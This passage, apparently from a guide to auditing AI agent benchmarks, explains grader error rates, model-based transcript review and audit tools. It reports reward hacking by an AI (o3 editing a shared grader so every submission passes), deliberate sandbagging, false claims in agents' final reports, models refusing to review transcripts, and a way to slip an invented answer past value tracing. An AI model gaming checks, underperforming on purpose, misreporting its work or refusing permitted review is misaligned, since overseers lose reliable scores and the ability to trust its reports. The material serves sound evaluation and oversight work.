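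Finding no errors in a sample of accepted runs puts an upper bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong (one minus the precision), but not on the false-positive rate, F, which is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose an agent gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader accepts all the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. F is 40%, but only 40 of the 940 accepted answers (4.3%) are wrong, and a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. If the same grader scored an agent with 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones, it would accept 360 wrong answers, and 78% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

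To estimate F, reviewers also need a sample of rejected runs. Let *q* be the share of all runs that the grader accepts and *w* the share of rejected runs that are really wrong. Then

F = *qe* / (*qe* + (1 − *q*)*w*)

If the grader accepts 44% of runs, and reviewers find that 5% of the sampled accepted runs and 90% of the sampled rejected runs are wrong, the false-positive rate, F, is about 4% and the true-positive rate, T, is about 88%.

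These calculations assume that the reviewers are right. If they notice only half of the wrong answers, the bound after 60 clean reviews roughly doubles, to 9.7%. On difficult material they may miss more than half, as the review of FrontierMath showed. The bound also applies only to the runs the sample was drawn from. A new agent may make mistakes that no earlier agent made, so evaluators who want to compare agents should sample each one separately.

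### Having models read the transcripts

Reading a long transcript can take a person hours, so evaluators often have a model read it first. CAISI built such a system to search for cheating and published advice based on the experience.

It recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, such as a model told to flag every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People then check the flagged runs and use the mistakes to refine the instructions. The model should cite the message numbers that support each flag so people can find the evidence quickly. The evaluators should save the human labels to test later versions of the system.

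CAISI also uses several models independently. Disagreement among them often points to an unclear instruction, and the number of models that flag a run is a rough measure of confidence.

The reviewer models struggled to infer from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them that information. On CTF challenges, they often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, because designers hide flags in so many ways. They became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Examples of what to flag and what to ignore also helped, as did clearer rules in the agent's own instructions. CAISI's guidance includes no error rates, so the size of these improvements is unclear.

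Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. They concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' scores on this measure by nearly 50%.

METR (2025) measured how well models detect misbehaviour in transcripts. Its MALT dataset contains records of agents working on METR's tasks, with human labels for reward hacking (gaming the scoring program) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught 80% to 90% of the cases. Seeing the agent's reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because reward hacking leaves traces in the agent's code.

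In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. All the models caught a case in which o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts with METR's original prompt.

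OpenTools' November 2026 news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, apparently describes the same study. It gives a detection rate of 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases caught, so only 40% of the flagged runs contained misbehaviour. That share depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. The table assumes a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

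| Share of runs with misbehaviour | Caught, per 10,000 runs | False alarms, per 10,000 runs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 3.3% | 323 | 484 | 40% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |

If a benchmark has 10,000 runs and cheating is rare, people reviewing the flagged runs would have to read several hundred transcripts without cheating to find about a hundred with it. That is far less work than reading all 10,000, but automatically failing every flagged run would mostly fail runs that didn't involve cheating.

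Hall and Thompson conclude that current models are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not suitable where nearly every case must be caught. The correction for grader errors also applies to these estimates. If a reviewer that catches 98% of misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others flags 8% of all runs, the estimated share with misbehaviour is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 3.2%.

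The detection rates may not hold for other agents. MALT has few natural examples of misbehaviour, and most of the sandbagging comes from models that were told to sabotage the task. Model reviewers can also be too trusting. According to Hall and Thompson, METR used models to investigate a swarm of agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

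### Auditing the benchmark, the task or the score

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, is for assessing a benchmark as a whole. Besides the recommendations on matching, tests and final states described earlier, it covers the task environment. Developers should state the versions of all tools, stop the evaluation if an outside service fails, and remove all data from the previous task. They should also provide a program that solves each task automatically, which amounts to running the reference solution as a control.

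The checklist also recommends looking for odd results in trial runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, seven had flaws in their tasks, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job. In KernelBench, the correct answers remained in the graphics processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

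A benchmark earns one point for each checklist item it satisfies, so a fatal flaw can lower the score by no more than a minor one does. The averaging in Scale's checkers has the same problem. Readers should look at the failed items rather than the total. Someone answering the checklist for a whole benchmark can also miss a mistake in a single task.

COBA (COmponent-based Benchmark Auditing) is part of *AgentSuite*, a platform for running and auditing agent benchmarks. It checks individual tasks for mismatches between the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It combines fixed rules with review by a language model. In the web shop challenge, it might detect that the task text specifies a flag of the form `CTF{...}` while the harness plants one that begins with `FLAG{`.

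According to the project's lay summary, COBA closely matches expert reviewers, finds problems that people tend to miss, and shows that flawed tasks can change evaluation results. The summary gives no figures for these claims. A method that compares the parts of a task can miss an error that all the parts share, such as a wrong reference answer that the scoring rule enforces.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by giving the auditor, a model, tools to inspect files, run code and look inside the containers where tasks run. The paper covers 168 benchmarks and argues that typically only this kind of investigation reveals answer leaks and changes in the environment.

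*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that applies four checks to a score a benchmark has already recorded, without changing the score.

1. It reruns the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and compares the result with the recorded score.
2. It traces each value in the answer to the output of a command, to material the agent read, or to text the agent typed. If the source remains unclear, a model judge votes three times on whether the agent earned the answer.
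3. It compares the agent's final report with the regraded result and looks for serious false claims.
4. It runs the agent five more times, or uses five existing runs, and checks whether all five receive the same grade (pass, partial or fail).

The researchers tried this on Terminal-Bench and on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, using runs from five agents on each. The table gives totals across all five agents, and a passing run can fail more than one check.

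| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed the tracing of values | 31 | 19 |
| Contained a serious false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Grade changed between repeated runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The 22.6% does not measure the grader's precision. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time passes five times in a row only 59% of the time, so it often fails the last check even if all its passes are correct. The published percentages also imply that 10 of the 34 passes that failed regrading belong to tasks whose grader can't run offline. The method could not confirm those passes, but it found nothing wrong with them.

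When the researchers repeated the runs, scores tended to fall on tasks with a recorded pass and rise on tasks with a recorded failure. These changes almost cancelled out, and the average score over all tasks rose by at most 0.03. A single pass can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do next time, even when the agent's overall score is about right.

The stability check's own results vary between sets of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25.3% of 87 tasks changed grade in one set of repeated runs, while 46.0% changed grade in another set that used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings.

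As a control for value tracing, Sediqin and colleagues inserted the reference answer into runs that had passed the check. The method flagged 36 of 38 runs when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written it. An agent could avoid detection by putting an invented answer in a script and running the script. The check can also flag an answer that the agent correctly worked out in its reasoning, if the judge decides that the task called for a computation. This resembles the problem of derived flags in CTF-ABACUS. Still, when the researchers checked by hand all 63 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the method had marked as unearned on Agents' Last Exam, they agreed with every verdict.

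Rerunning a grader can't show that one of its rules is wrong. Scale's checkers would have given the corrupted documents the same high scores again.

| Method | What it examines | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | The design of a whole benchmark | A knowledgeable person and the benchmark's code | Mistakes in single tasks |
| COBA | Whether the parts of each task agree | The task, tools, expected answer and scoring rules | Errors that all the parts share, and answers the agent didn't earn |
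| Trust layer | One recorded score | The agent's record, its saved output and a grader that still runs | Wrong rules that give the same verdict every time |

The methods complement each other, but none is a substitute for the control that contains one deliberate error. A developer with little time should probably start with the controls, because they need no agent runs and give a clear result for each task.

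### What a benchmark report should disclose

Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the grader's input, rubric and decision with every submission. With these records, a developer can report five facts that readers need to interpret a score. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Fact | What to state | Example for the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version | The code version, matching rule and, for a judge, the model and prompt | Version 1.3, exact comparison after trimming spaces |
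| Graded fraction | How many runs received a verdict, and how the score treats the rest | 492 of 500, with the other 8 counted as failures |
| Attempts allowed | Submissions per run, runs per task, and whether the agent learns the verdict | One submission, five runs, verdict hidden |
| Measured error rates | Results of the controls and of human review, with sample sizes, for each agent | 0 of 60 accepted runs wrong, 2 of 60 rejected runs right |
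| Regrade differences | How many verdicts change when the current grader scores the saved submissions | 1 pass became a failure, 4 failures became passes |

The grader's version matters because correcting a grader can change a model's score by as much as the difference between two models' scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, an overly strict numeric check understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Without a version number, readers can't tell whether a score was produced before or after such a correction.

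Readers can use the graded fraction to calculate how far missing verdicts could move a score. If ungraded runs count as failures, the published score is the lowest possible score, and the highest is the published score plus the ungraded share. For the Generalist on HAL, the range was 30% to 79%.

The differences reported after a regrade should include changes in both directions. If ten passes become failures and ten failures become passes, the overall score stays the same although 20 verdicts have changed, and those changes may favour one agent over another.

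Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders check all of this. CAISI points out that other researchers used SWE-bench's public logs to measure how much agents had gained by looking up bug fixes in a project's version history. If transcripts would reveal the answers to a private benchmark, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describing the settings and how the evaluators reviewed the runs.
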